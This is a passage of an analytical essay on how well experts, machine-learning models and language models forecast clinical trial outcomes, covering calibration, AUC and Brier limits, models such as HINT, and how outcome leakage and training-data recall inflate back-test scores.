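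In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) used a randomised trial to test whether practice improves experts' forecasts. They recruited 148 experts in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma and randomly assigned some of them to a short training module, in which the experts forecast five recently completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. Both groups then made a total of 1,217 forecasts on 25 ongoing trials. The trained group scored 0.21 and the untrained group 0.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

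That is not surprising, because no one can learn from five outcomes that their 70% forecasts should have been 55%. The experts also had little to correct, since both groups were already well calibrated, which Doussau and colleagues had not expected. Both groups scored significantly better than 0.25, but a constant forecast could have done the same if few of the trials succeeded. The AUCs of 0.70 and 0.73 are better evidence that these experts could tell promising trials from unpromising ones.

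These studies' results seem to conflict on whether experts are too hopeful. The oncologists expected 34% of trials to succeed and 40% did, while the investigators expected 60% and 43% did. People may be optimistic about their own work, or at least want to sound confident about it, a possibility that Benjamin and colleagues raise. But the neurology study did not find that researchers involved in a trial were more hopeful about the treatment than outsiders. The different mix of trials could also explain the difference, since only 12 of the investigators' trials concerned cancer.

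I would not put much weight on the oncologists' pessimism anyway.

A gap of six percentage points is less than one trial when three specialties with five trials each give at most 15 trials. The investigators' gap of 16 points, on 104 trials, is more than three times what chance would usually produce. It may understate their optimism, since Benjamin and colleagues suspect that successful trials were reported sooner and so were more likely to enter the analysis.

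A study can survey many experts and still provide little evidence of their forecasting skill if it covers few trials. Asking another hundred oncologists about the same 15 trials would measure oncologists' opinions more precisely but add no outcomes. With six successes and nine failures, a forecaster who could not tell them apart would get an AUC below 0.34 or above 0.66 about one time in three. The oncologists' AUC of 0.52 and the roughly 0.70 in Doussau and colleagues' study could therefore come from groups of similar ability that happened to face different trials.

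### The limit set by chance

More than a fifth of the investigators gave their trial at least a 90% chance of a significant result. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some may have misunderstood how trials work, since investigators should rarely forecast above 80% for a trial with 80% power and a realistic assumed effect.

The same reasoning gives a limit on how well anyone can forecast. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* compares each outcome to the toss of a possibly biased coin, for which the best forecast is the coin's true probability. Even that forecast has an error, because each toss comes up either heads or tails.

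If 1,000 trials each have 90% power and 60% of the drugs work, then 540 of the 600 trials of working drugs succeed and 60 fail by chance. Of the 400 trials of drugs that don't work, 10 succeed by chance (the 2.5% false positive rate) and 390 fail. In total, 550 trials succeed, so a forecaster who always says 55% gets a Brier score of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.248.

A forecaster who knew exactly which drugs work would do best to forecast 90% for those drugs and 2.5% for the rest. The expected squared error would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a working drug and 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.024 for a useless one, for an average of 0.064. Most of this error comes from working drugs whose trials fail by chance. No forecaster could expect a lower error without predicting the chance variation in individual trials. The same limit applies to the AUC, which could not be expected to exceed about 0.92.

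The observed success rate cannot tell us where this limit is. Very different combinations of drug quality and power produce almost the same rate:

| Drugs that work | Power | Trials that succeed | Brier score, constant forecast | Best possible Brier score | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 55% | 0.248 | 0.064 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 60% | 54% | 0.248 | 0.218 | 0.60 |

In the second case, nearly all the drugs work but the trials are too small to show it reliably, so the results depend mostly on luck. A score of 0.22 would be mediocre in the first case but close to the best possible in the second. The investigators' AUC of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.85) is evidence against the second case as a general description of trials, because it would be hard to achieve if the limit were 0.60.

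Both cases assume that a drug either works as well as the trial's designers hoped or not at all. Real drugs can work half as well as hoped, or better than anyone expected. A trial with 90% power for the assumed effect has only about a 37% chance of success if the true effect is half as large, and more than a 99% chance if it is one and a half times as large. Returning to the 60% of drugs that work, let a third of them have half the assumed effect, a third the assumed effect, and a third one and a half times that effect. About 46% of trials then succeed, and the scores change as follows:

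| What the forecaster knows | Every working drug has the assumed effect | Effects vary |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall success rate | 0.248 | 0.249 |
| Which drugs work | 0.064 | 0.121 |
| The exact effect of each drug | 0.064 | 0.075 |

When effects vary in size, knowing only that a drug works is much less useful than before, and the expected score almost doubles, from 0.064 to 0.121. Knowing the size of each effect recovers most of the difference. The limit for a forecaster with perfect knowledge changes only slightly, because large effects make some trials nearly certain to succeed while small ones make others close to a coin toss.

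Because effect sizes are uncertain, it makes sense to calculate a trial's chance of success from its design instead of borrowing a fixed rate. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* does this by simulating trials from assumptions about the drug's true efficacy, the number of patients and the result required for success. It also accounts for how companies choose which drugs to take further. Drugs reach phase 3 partly because they did well in phase 2, and some did well through luck. A forecaster who assumes that the phase 2 effect will recur in full will therefore usually be too optimistic.

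Nobody has perfect knowledge of a drug before its trial, since the trial is run to find out whether it works. We should also expect trials to be hard to forecast because, for ethical reasons, researchers are supposed to assign patients to treatments at random only if the medical community is uncertain which is better. Trials with an obvious answer should therefore rarely take place.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out a similar feature of sport, where leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched and results uncertain. Prediction markets on American football games had a Brier score only about 0.04 better than a forecast of 50% every time, while professional forecasters on a site with mostly geopolitical questions beat that baseline by 0.13. Doussau and colleagues' cancer experts beat it by 0.03 to 0.04. The questions are too different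 for an exact comparison, but a small improvement on trials may reflect a lot of skill.

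## What models achieve on past trials

A computer model can learn from thousands of trials, far more than an expert can study closely. Researchers were building models specifically to predict trial outcomes before general-purpose language models could attempt the task, and they still compare newer methods with those early models.

### How a predictor is built

The models start from a table of past trials or drug programmes, with one row per case. Every column except the last is a feature, a fact that might help predict the outcome. Features can describe the drug (such as its chemical structure), the disease, the protocol (such as the number of patients and the rules on who may enrol) and the sponsor (such as how often its earlier drugs succeeded). The last column is the label, which records whether the case succeeded.

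Researchers split the rows into a training set and a test set. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels in the training set, and the researchers then check its outputs on the test set. The model gives each row a number between 0 and 1, which people usually read as a probability of success. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a number in that range. A random forest builds many decision trees, each of which sorts rows with a series of yes-or-no questions, and averages the trees' outputs.

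Lo, Siah and Wong, whose estimates of past success rates appear above, applied this approach in *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals* (2017). Their data covered several thousand drug programmes from 2003 to 2015 in 15 disease groups and included over 140 features.

With that many features, missing data is a serious problem. If each of 140 features were missing from just 2% of rows, independently of the others, only about 6% of rows would be complete. Deleting the incomplete rows would discard most of the data and could bias the model, because programmes with complete records are probably not typical. Lo and his co-authors instead used imputation, which fills each gap with an estimate. In the version that Fu and colleagues describe as the best performer, the estimate comes from the most similar rows, and a random forest then makes the prediction.

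The AUC for predicting whether a drug would win approval was 0.78 from phase 2 and 0.81 from phase 3. The most useful features were the trial's outcome, its status, how quickly it enrolled patients, how long it lasted, whether the drug was already approved for another disease, and the sponsor's track record.

The model predicts approval, and the trial's outcome is one of its most important inputs. MIT Sloan's 2019 press release, *Using data science to forecast clinical trial outcomes may help biomedical stakeholders*, nevertheless described this work as a way to "predict the outcomes of randomized clinical trials". The model could help a company with phase 2 results decide whether to pay for phase 3, but it would not help anyone forecast the phase 2 results themselves.

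### The Novartis challenge

The drug company Novartis later invited its own staff to beat this model. *Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest, which ran from October 2019 to March 2020. More than 50 teams submitted about 3,000 models. The teams received data on 4,903 programmes that had succeeded or failed before 2016, and had to predict approval for another 1,998 with outcomes in 2016 or later. Of those 1,998, 186 (9.3%) succeeded.

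The winning team's model had an AUC of 0.88 and the runner-up's had 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the earlier model after retraining on the same data. Both teams relied mainly on XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The winners, mostly biostatisticians, also added features based on their knowledge of drug development. One of their strongest predictors was the size of a drug's phase 2 trials relative to the average for the disease.

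Part of the improvement would be useless in practice. Failed programmes usually end sooner than successful ones, so among those whose trials finished after 2018, only 1.8% of the known outcomes were approvals. Both teams noticed this and lowered their forecasts for these programmes, and the winners lowered theirs to between 0.1% and 10%. This improved their scores, but a company with a promising drug in 2019 could not infer from its trial's recent completion that the drug would probably fail. Some features also reflected decisions that companies had already made. For example, a phase 2 programme may be small because the company gave up after one trial.

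The organisers checked whether teams had overfitted their models to the test data. During the contest, teams could see their scores on half of the test set, and these scores closely matched the final ones. But the final scores covered the whole test set, including that half, which makes the match weaker evidence against overfitting.

The contest is unusual in this field because it ranked models by the quality of their probabilities. It used log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If a drug wins approval, a forecast of 0.1% produces a loss of 6.9, while a forecast of 5% produces a loss of 3.0. If the drug fails, the loss from the 0.1% forecast is only 0.05 lower. Both leading teams therefore kept their forecasts away from 0% and 100%.

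All of the top ten teams beat the earlier model on log loss, but only two beat it on AUC. The other eight gave better probabilities but were no better at telling successes from failures, so comparing AUC alone would not have shown their improvement. Siah and colleagues suggest that more teams improved on log loss than on AUC partly because they were trying to optimise log loss.

### How HINT works

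HINT (Hierarchical Interaction Network) is a neural network designed to predict a trial's outcome before the trial starts. Its inputs are the drug's molecular structure, the disease and the trial's eligibility criteria. It converts each input into an embedding, a list of 100 numbers that summarises it.

To encode a drug, HINT treats its molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds. Each atom starts with a description that includes its element and electrical charge. HINT repeatedly combines each description with information from neighbouring atoms, so that the description reflects the surrounding part of the molecule. It then merges the descriptions into one embedding for the drug. If the trial tests several drugs, HINT averages their embeddings.

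Diseases have standard codes that form a hierarchy. For example, the code for a tumour of the right ureter falls under the code for tumours of the ureter, which falls under the one for tumours of the urinary organs. HINT represents each disease as a weighted average of the disease's own embedding and those of the broader categories above it. The representation of a rare disease can therefore draw on data about more common diseases in the same categories.

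HINT uses Clinical-BERT, an early language model trained on medical text, to turn each sentence of the eligibility criteria into 768 numbers. It then applies filters of four widths to detect patterns at different scales and reduces the result to 100 numbers.

Before training HINT on trial outcomes, Fu and colleagues trained parts of it on related tasks. Five small networks learned to predict from a drug's molecular structure how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes it, and whether it is toxic. Another learned to predict the past success rate of trials for a given disease.

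HINT joins all this information in a fixed graph of 13 nodes. One node combines the drug, the disease and the eligibility criteria, and another adds the disease's past success rate to that combination. A separate node combines the five drug properties, and a last node combines everything. Information passes along the connections several times, with learned weights, and HINT then converts the last node's embedding into a single probability. If the molecule is missing, HINT estimates its embedding from the disease and the eligibility criteria.

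HINT's inputs do not include the number of patients, the primary endpoint or the sponsor, although the TOP dataset records the size and sponsor of each trial. A larger trial has more power, but HINT gives a small trial and a large one the same forecast if they test the same drug on the same kind of patients.

### What HINT achieved

For the 2022 version of the paper, Fu and colleagues trained HINT on trials that finished before 2014 and tested it on trials that started after that. This split left out about 5,000 of the 17,538 trials. HINT's AUC was 0.576 in phase 1, 0.645 in phase 2 and 0.723 in phase 3. Logistic regression with similar inputs scored 0.520, 0.587 and 0.650. In phase 3, logistic regression's improvement over chance (an AUC of 0.5) was about two thirds of HINT's.

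The next best model in phase 3, COMPOSE, had an AUC of 0.700. The published margin of error on HINT's AUC is only 0.006, but it reflects variation across the 30 times Fu and colleagues trained the model and leaves out chance differences in which trials were in the test set. A different sample of 1,140 similar trials would typically shift the AUC by about 0.016. The comparison is more reliable than that figure suggests because both models were tested on the same trials, but HINT's lead of 0.023 is still not large.

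HINT's results depended heavily on the labels. In the 2021 version, which used p-values from the registry, the AUC was 0.817 in phase 1, 0.761 in phase 2 and 0.726 in phase 3. When the labels and the selection of trials changed in the second version, phase 1 went from the easiest phase to the hardest, and HINT did little better than guessing on phase 1 trials.

Some of HINT's skill probably comes from differences in success rates between diseases. In the previous section, a forecaster who knew only the approval rate for each disease area had an AUC of 0.67 on phase 3 programmes. That forecaster predicted a different outcome, but HINT has similar information because it learns each disease's past success rate. Among phase 3 cancer trials alone, HINT's AUC was only 0.595. Disease rates cannot explain all of its skill, since its AUC was 0.805 among trials of respiratory diseases, though the test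 set included only about 96 of these.

An analysis of HINT's errors also suggests that its predictions were better when the disease had appeared in the training set, while the drug's appearance there made no visible difference. About 35% of the drugs had appeared in the training set, whether HINT's prediction was right or wrong. For disease codes, the share was 93% when the prediction was right and 81% when it was wrong.

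### Later models

SPOT, a successor to HINT, puts trials on similar topics in chronological order so that it can learn from earlier trials in the same area (Wang, Theodorou and colleagues, 2023, in *PyTrial*, a software package that includes both models). The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that SPOT improved on earlier methods by 21.5% in phase 1, 8.9% in phase 2 and 5.5% in phase 3.

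These percentages refer to PR-AUC, a different measure from the AUC used so far. It is roughly the share of predicted successes that succeed, averaged over every cut-off for calling a trial a success. A forecaster who guesses gets a PR-AUC about equal to the success rate. In phase 1, HINT's PR-AUC was 0.567 on a test set in which 55.3% of trials succeeded, so it was barely better than guessing. The largest percentage gain, 21.5%, came in this phase, where HINT had been weakest, and would bring the PR-AUC to about 0.69.

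Other researchers changed the drug information a model uses or which trials it predicts. *Cross‐Modal Graph Contrastive Learning with Cellular Images* reports that a model that first learned to relate molecules to images of cells outperformed HINT. *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* describes a version of HINT that can skip a trial when its confidence is low.

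The meaning of the labels became less clear as other researchers reused TOP. Fu and colleagues defined success as meeting the primary endpoint, but *PyTrial*, which includes the same data, describes the task as predicting whether a trial leads to commercial approval.

In *TrialBench*, Chen and colleagues also changed the labels by combining TOP's with trials that had stopped early for reasons such as poor enrolment, which they counted as failures. Their model encodes the drug and disease much as HINT does but adds many other features from the registry. Its AUC was 0.782 in phase 1, 0.771 in phase 2, 0.741 in phase 3 and 0.642 in phase 4, which covers trials after approval.

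Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the data to training and 20% to testing. A model can therefore be trained on a trial that finished in 2022 and tested on one from 2012. It can also be trained on one trial of a drug and tested on another trial of the same drug. A real forecaster has no access to later trials, so a random split probably makes the task easier than real forecasting.

### Comparing the results

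| Model | What counts as success | Data | Training and test split | Phase 1 AUC | Phase 2 AUC | Phase 3 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues | Drug approved | Commercial databases, 2003–2015 | Held-out programmes | – | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Novartis winners (Siah and colleagues) | Drug approved | Newer versions of the same databases | Outcome before 2016, or later | – | 0.88 | – |
| HINT, 2021 version (Fu and colleagues) | p-value below 0.05 | ClinicalTrials.gov | By date, in 2014 | 0.817 | 0.761 | 0.726 |
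| HINT, 2022 version (Fu and colleagues) | Primary endpoint met | ClinicalTrials.gov, labelled by hand | Finished before 2014, or started after | 0.576 | 0.645 | 0.723 |
| Logistic regression, 2022 version (Fu and colleagues) | Primary endpoint met | Same as HINT, 2022 | Same as HINT, 2022 | 0.520 | 0.587 | 0.650 |
| *TrialBench* model (Chen and colleagues) | Passed the phase; some stopped trials count as failures | TOP and ClinicalTrials.gov | Random, 80% and 20% | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.741 |

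AUC is not a fair way to rank these models because they were tested differently. The Novartis winners' AUC of 0.88 is for predicting approval after the phase 2 results are known, while HINT's 0.645 is for predicting a phase 2 trial's outcome before it starts. The *TrialBench* model had different labels, more features and an easier split than HINT, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed to its apparently much better performance in phase 1.

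Only models tested on the same cases can be compared fairly. HINT did better than logistic regression on the 2022 test sets, and the Novartis winners did better than the retrained approval model. The table does not show whether models are better than experts. The principal investigators in the previous section had an AUC of 0.76 on their own trials, higher than HINT's 0.723 in phase 3, but HINT was not tested on those trials.

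### When most trials succeed

Many studies also report accuracy (the share of predictions that were right) and F1. To calculate either, researchers must turn each probability into a yes or no, usually by counting 50% or more as a predicted success. Both measures can make a poor model look good when most trials succeed.

HINT's phase 3 test set contains 854 successes and 286 failures. HINT classified 874 of the 1,140 trials correctly, an accuracy of 77%. Always predicting success would have been right 854 times, or 75%. HINT's F1 was 0.847, slightly below the 0.86 that always predicting success would have scored. In phases 1 and 2, HINT's F1 was 0.665 and 0.620, while the same rule would have scored 0.71 in both.

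HINT is still more useful than that rule. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it identified roughly half of the 286 failures, whereas the rule would identify none. Balanced accuracy shows this difference because it averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies.

| Forecaster on HINT's phase 3 test set | Successes identified | Failures identified | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
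|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts success | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0.86 | 50% |
| HINT (shares estimated from its accuracy and F1) | 86% | 48% | 77% | 0.85 | 67% |
| Invented optimist | 95% | 20% | 76% | 0.86 | 58% |

The optimistic forecaster in the last row predicts success for four out of five trials that failed, but has almost the same accuracy as HINT and a slightly higher F1 score.

Language models may have the same weakness. When researchers compared HINT with GPT-4, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2023, GPT-4 was poor at identifying trials that failed. One possible reason is that language models learn from published text, and Fu and colleagues note that publications about trials are skewed towards successes. On a test set where three quarters of the trials succeed, a model with this weakness could have a high accuracy and F1 but be of little use to someone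 trying to avoid a failure.

When failures are more common than successes, a model can achieve high accuracy by always predicting failure. In the Novartis test set, this would have been right for 91% of programmes without identifying a single approval. Munos, Niederreiter and Riccaboni avoid this problem by reporting balanced accuracy. Their models averaged 83% to 89% at predicting whether drug projects would succeed, compared with 56% to 70% for a method based on past success rates. Balanced accuracy is stronger evidence of skill than ordinary accuracy, but it still treats forecasts of 51% and 99% as the same prediction.

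### What the studies report about their probabilities

Most of these studies measure only discrimination, and a model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. The main results for the approval model are AUCs. Chen and colleagues report AUC, PR-AUC, F1, accuracy, precision and recall for their approval predictions, none of which directly tests calibration. The Novartis contest used log loss, which, like the Brier score, depends on both calibration and discrimination.

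Fu and colleagues come closer to checking calibration. They plot the proportions of successes and failures at different levels of HINT's predicted probability, which is much of what such a check requires, but they use the plot to show that successful and failed trials received different forecasts. Their numerical measures are AUC, PR-AUC and F1.

Fu and colleagues also publish HINT's probabilities for ten well-known trials. HINT gave a trial of the heart failure drug Entresto a 47.6% chance of success, and the trial failed. They present this as a warning that could have alerted the company. The estimate was well below the 75% success rate in the phase 3 test set, but a company would be unlikely to cancel a major trial that had a nearly even chance of success. HINT gave 49.8% to a failed lung cancer trial and 55.6% to a successful trial in a rare bone disease. Counting one as a predicted failure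 and the other as a predicted success exaggerates a difference of less than six percentage points. Ten selected examples cannot establish calibration, and several involve antibodies or other proteins, which HINT was not designed to encode.

HINT is trained to minimise log loss, which encourages sensible probabilities, but a model can fit its training data well and still be badly calibrated on later trials. In phase 3, 66% of HINT's training trials succeeded, compared with 75% of its test trials. A model that had learned the training rate would give probabilities that were about nine percentage points too low on average, unless its features accounted for the rise, but its AUC would not necessarily fall.

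The *TrialBench* results for phase 4 suggest that the model was far too optimistic. Its precision, recall and accuracy imply that it classified about 97% of trials as successes, although only about 40% succeeded. If the cut-off was the usual 50%, it gave nearly every trial at least an even chance. Its AUC was 0.642, so it still ranked trials somewhat better than chance. Recalibration, which adjusts a forecaster's probabilities to fit its past record, might have corrected much of the optimism without changing that ranking.

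Siah (2021), in *Analytics for Accelerating Biomedical Innovation*, hopes that models like the approval model will help investors find drug projects that match the risks they are willing to take. Calibration matters a great deal for this use, because investors can learn from a ranking which of two drugs is more likely to be approved, but they need a probability to decide how much to pay for either. Lo and colleagues published estimates for every drug then in development. Many of those drugs have since succeeded or failed, so their outcomes could be used to test the model's calibration, which an AUC does not measure.

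## How the answer leaks into tests on past trials

In a back-test, a forecaster predicts events whose outcomes are already public. Researchers like back-tests because they can score the forecasts immediately, and the AUC of every model in the previous section comes from one. The score is meaningful only if the forecaster had no access to the outcomes. A forecaster can learn a past trial's outcome from a registry field that changed after the trial ended, the record of a related trial, a language model's training data or a web search.

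Leaks like these are common wherever researchers use machine learning. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that lists 648 affected papers in 30 fields. In its own tests on 2,047 datasets, some leaks barely mattered, changing the AUC by less than 0.005, while others changed it by more than 0.07. An audit therefore has to find each leak and measure how much it adds to the score.

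### An audit of 675 cancer trials

Fezzi did this for phase 3 cancer trials that started after 2015 and had posted results by October 2026. Of the 675 trials, 509 finished and 166 stopped early. Four language models estimated the probability that each trial would finish: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The prompt described the trial's design, including the disease, drugs, endpoints, number of patients and eligibility criteria, but left out the title and NCT identifier. For comparison, Fezzi trained an XGBoost model, the type that the leading Novartis teams used, on 1,691 trials that had started by 2015.

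How well the models separated completed trials from stopped ones depended heavily on the information they had, as their AUCs show:

| Model | Full record | Without enrolment | Identifier and title only | 136 trials that ended later, without enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.899 | 0.887 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.844 | 0.835 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.813 | 0.590 |
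| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.717 | 0.574 |
| XGBoost | 0.716 | 0.556 | – | 0.566 |

An AUC of 0.923 would be extraordinary for a real forecast, while 0.722 is modest. Claude also helped write the audit's code and text, but Fezzi released every prompt and reply, so other researchers can check the figures.

### Fields that change after the outcome

When a sponsor registers a trial, it enters the number of patients it plans to recruit in the enrolment field. After the trial ends, the sponsor replaces this with the number who joined. If the trial stopped early, this is the number who had joined by then, so the enrolment field partly records the outcome, even though it looks like part of the trial's design.

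The registry's version history contains both planned and actual enrolment. Median actual enrolment was 296 patients for completed trials and 96 for stopped trials. Ranking the trials by actual enrolment alone gives an AUC of 0.659. The median completed trial recruited 102% of its target and the median stopped trial 47%, so ranking by the ratio of actual to planned enrolment gives a higher AUC of 0.755, which is also higher than XGBoost achieved with all its fields. Planned enrolment, the only one of these figures available before a trial starts, has an AUC of 0.455, which is no better than guessing.

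XGBoost got about three quarters of its apparent skill above chance from this leak. Its AUC fell from 0.716 to 0.556 without the enrolment field, and using planned enrolment instead raised it only to 0.566. The language models' AUCs fell by much less, between 0.024 and 0.051. The leak therefore inflated every forecaster's AUC but hid part of the language models' advantage over XGBoost. Claude's lead grew from 0.21 to 0.34 when the enrolment field was removed.

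Checking a list of fields might not reveal the leak. For *TrialBench*, Chen and colleagues sensibly kept only features available before a trial starts, but enrolment would pass that rule because the field exists from the first day and only the number in it changes. Comparing each record as first registered with the current version is more reliable. When Fezzi did this with enrolment left out, no language model's AUC changed by more than 0.014, so the other edits revealed little about the outcome. Free text could still contain clues. In 91 trials, the eligibility criteria included a word beginning with "terminat" or "discontinu", though most of these referred to a patient's earlier treatment or to side effects.

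Whether a data field leaks the answer also depends on when the forecast is supposed to be made. The Novartis teams could properly use the actual size of phase 2 trials because they made their approval forecasts after phase 2 had ended. The same number would be a leak in a forecast of whether the phase 2 trial would finish.

### What the choice of trials reveals

Which questions are selected can leak information even if no field reveals the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 back-test can deduce that the answer is no. The Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the question could only have an answer already if she had died. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset,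 and at least 10% in another, were easy for this reason.

Trials allow the same deduction. Suppose a 2026 back-test includes a trial that began in 2023 and has survival at five years as its primary endpoint. If the trial was included because its status is final, it almost certainly stopped early. Fezzi's prompts omitted the start date, which blocks the simplest version of this reasoning, but a model that can identify the trial may be able to supply the date itself. XGBoost's inputs included the start year.

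Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. For questions about trial completion, a tester could include only trials whose originally planned end date has passed. This would also reduce the problem with recently finished programmes in the Novartis contest.

### Related trials on both sides of a split

Companies often run several trials of the same drug, and these trials tend to have similar outcomes. If a random split put Biogen's ENGAGE trial in the training set and EMERGE in the test set, a model could use the fact that ENGAGE stopped to predict that EMERGE would too. Both trials stopped on the same day, so nobody forecasting beforehand could have done this.

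Fezzi measured this effect with a simple model that predicts completion from the words in a trial's description. The 675 trials were split into groups, and the model forecast each group after training on the others. Its AUC was 0.667 when the groups were random, but 0.597 when all the trials in a drug programme stayed in the same group. About two fifths of the model's apparent skill had therefore come from related trials. Training on trials that started by 2015 gave a similar AUC of 0.580.

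A model can fairly use results from earlier trials of the same drug if they were public on the date of the supposed forecast. A real forecaster would want to know that a similar trial failed last year. Splitting the trials by start date does not guarantee that the earlier results were public. A trial that began in 2013 may have reported in 2019, so training on its outcome gives the model information that was not available when a 2016 trial began.

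The random split in *TrialBench* takes neither precaution, and researchers have reused it in later work. *AUTOCT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose and fill in features for a conventional prediction model. Its 100 test trials came from the *TrialBench* test set, so related trials may have somewhat raised its AUCs of 0.753, 0.639 and 0.702 for phases 1 to 3.

### Recall from training

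A language model's training text can include registry entries, press releases and journal articles about the trials it later has to forecast. The model may then recall the outcome, or at least recognise the trial and recall how the drug fared.

To find out how often this was possible, Fezzi used a recognition probe. The prompt gave the trial's design without its title, identifier or enrolment, and asked for the identifier and outcome if the model recognised the trial. The models claimed to recognise 89% to 99% of the trials, so the claim alone was worthless as evidence. A correct identifier is much stronger evidence, because it has eight digits and hundreds of thousands of trials have one, so a model could hardly guess it from the design.

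| Model | Exact identifier returned | Recalled outcome correct | AUC on trials it identified | AUC on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 0.919 | 0.849 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 79% | 0.860 | 0.819 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 82% | 0.841 | 0.817 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 72% | 0.712 | 0.716 |

The AUCs in this table come from forecasts without enrolment. The second column covers only trials for which the model gave a definite outcome. Its figures are less impressive than they look, because about three quarters of all the trials were completed. Of the trials that Claude said had been terminated, 30% had in fact run to completion, and for DeepSeek the figure was 53%. Still, the recalled outcomes were very informative, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.82 when used as forecasts.

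Claude did noticeably better on trials it had identified, but DeepSeek did not. A model may have seen a trial even if it fails to return the trial's identifier. On the 178 trials that none of the four models identified, Claude's AUC was still 0.819, which could reflect skill, partial recall or both.

Another prompt gave the models only the trial's identifier and title, and invited them to use anything they remembered. Every model's AUC was within 0.016 of the AUC it reached when given the full trial design except enrolment. Once a model had the identifier and title, the eligibility criteria, endpoints and other details did not measurably improve its AUC.

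A trial's title usually names the drug and the disease, and a prompt containing only those two facts gave AUCs of 0.73 to 0.87. Some of that performance reflects legitimate knowledge, such as which types of drug tend to have problems, rather than recall of the results. But it undermines the claim that a high score on past trials shows a model can analyse a trial's design.

### Titles, article codes and the primary endpoint

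Fezzi's trials test whether models recall if a trial was completed. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, tested whether models could identify trials that had met their primary endpoint. The test used 250 cancer trials from seven major medical journals, and 58.4% of the trials had met the endpoint. Given the title and abstract, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 were right 96% to 97% of the time, as expected, because the abstract normally states the result. Given only the title, they were right 79% to 88% of the time.

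Some titles state the result, but too few to explain this accuracy. When Windisch rewrote the articles to reverse their findings, only 13 of the 250 titles needed changes. A model that got those 13 right and guessed "positive" for the rest would be right about 61% of the time. The accuracy above that level must come from recall or from more ordinary clues, such as the type of treatment.

The models were also right 63% to 67% of the time when they had only the article's DOI, a code that identifies a publication. For two of the three models, the 95% confidence interval ran from 57% to 69%, so they may have been no more accurate than always answering "positive". But when their accuracy on successes and their accuracy on failures were averaged, all three scored 63% to 66%, compared with 50% for always answering "positive", so the DOIs did contain some signal. The models could have used this signal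 without remembering individual trials, because a DOI can reveal the journal and the year, and journals may differ in how often they publish positive trials.

Windisch also tested whether models follow their memory or the text when the two conflict. Given the reversed abstracts, the models gave the reversed answer 96% to 99% of the time, and adding the original DOI lowered this only slightly. A model that is given the results will therefore mostly use them. A forecasting test doesn't provide results, so nothing in the prompt would contradict a remembered outcome.

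### Asking a model to forget

One apparently easy remedy is to tell the model to use only what it could have known before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They told the models to ignore everything after 1 January 2023, and compared questions that had resolved before every model's training cutoff (the date its developer says its training data ends) with questions that had resolved after all the cutoffs.

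If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap. Human forecasters on Metaculus had Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests the two groups of questions were about equally hard, while the models scored 0.11 and 0.24.

When Li and colleagues asked the models for step-by-step explanations, more than 98% of the explanations contained no explicit reference to later events, but the gap remained. It was larger for models trained to reason, even though their explanations appeared to contain slightly fewer such references. A model may therefore have known a trial's outcome even if its explanation mentions only enrolment and past success rates.

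### Why a split by posting date fails

Another common check is to see whether a model does worse on newer trials, which it is less likely to have seen. Fezzi sorted the 675 trials by the year their results first appeared on the registry:

| Results posted | Trials | Claude's AUC, without enrolment | XGBoost's AUC, with enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2022 | 295 | 0.915 | 0.789 |
| 2023–2024 | 243 | 0.887 | 0.735 |
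| 2025 or later | 137 | 0.886 | 0.550 |

Claude's AUC hardly falls on the newer trials, while XGBoost, which has no memory of the test trials, does much worse. This could mean that the newer trials are harder and that Claude handles them unusually well, which would suggest that it isn't relying on memorisation.

That conclusion would be wrong, partly because Claude had already seen trials from even the newest group in training. All 675 trials had finished collecting data for their primary endpoints by 16 December 2025, before Claude's training cutoff in June 2026, and Claude returned the exact identifier for 66% of the newest group. Its AUC would also stay level if it recalled trials equally well in all three groups.

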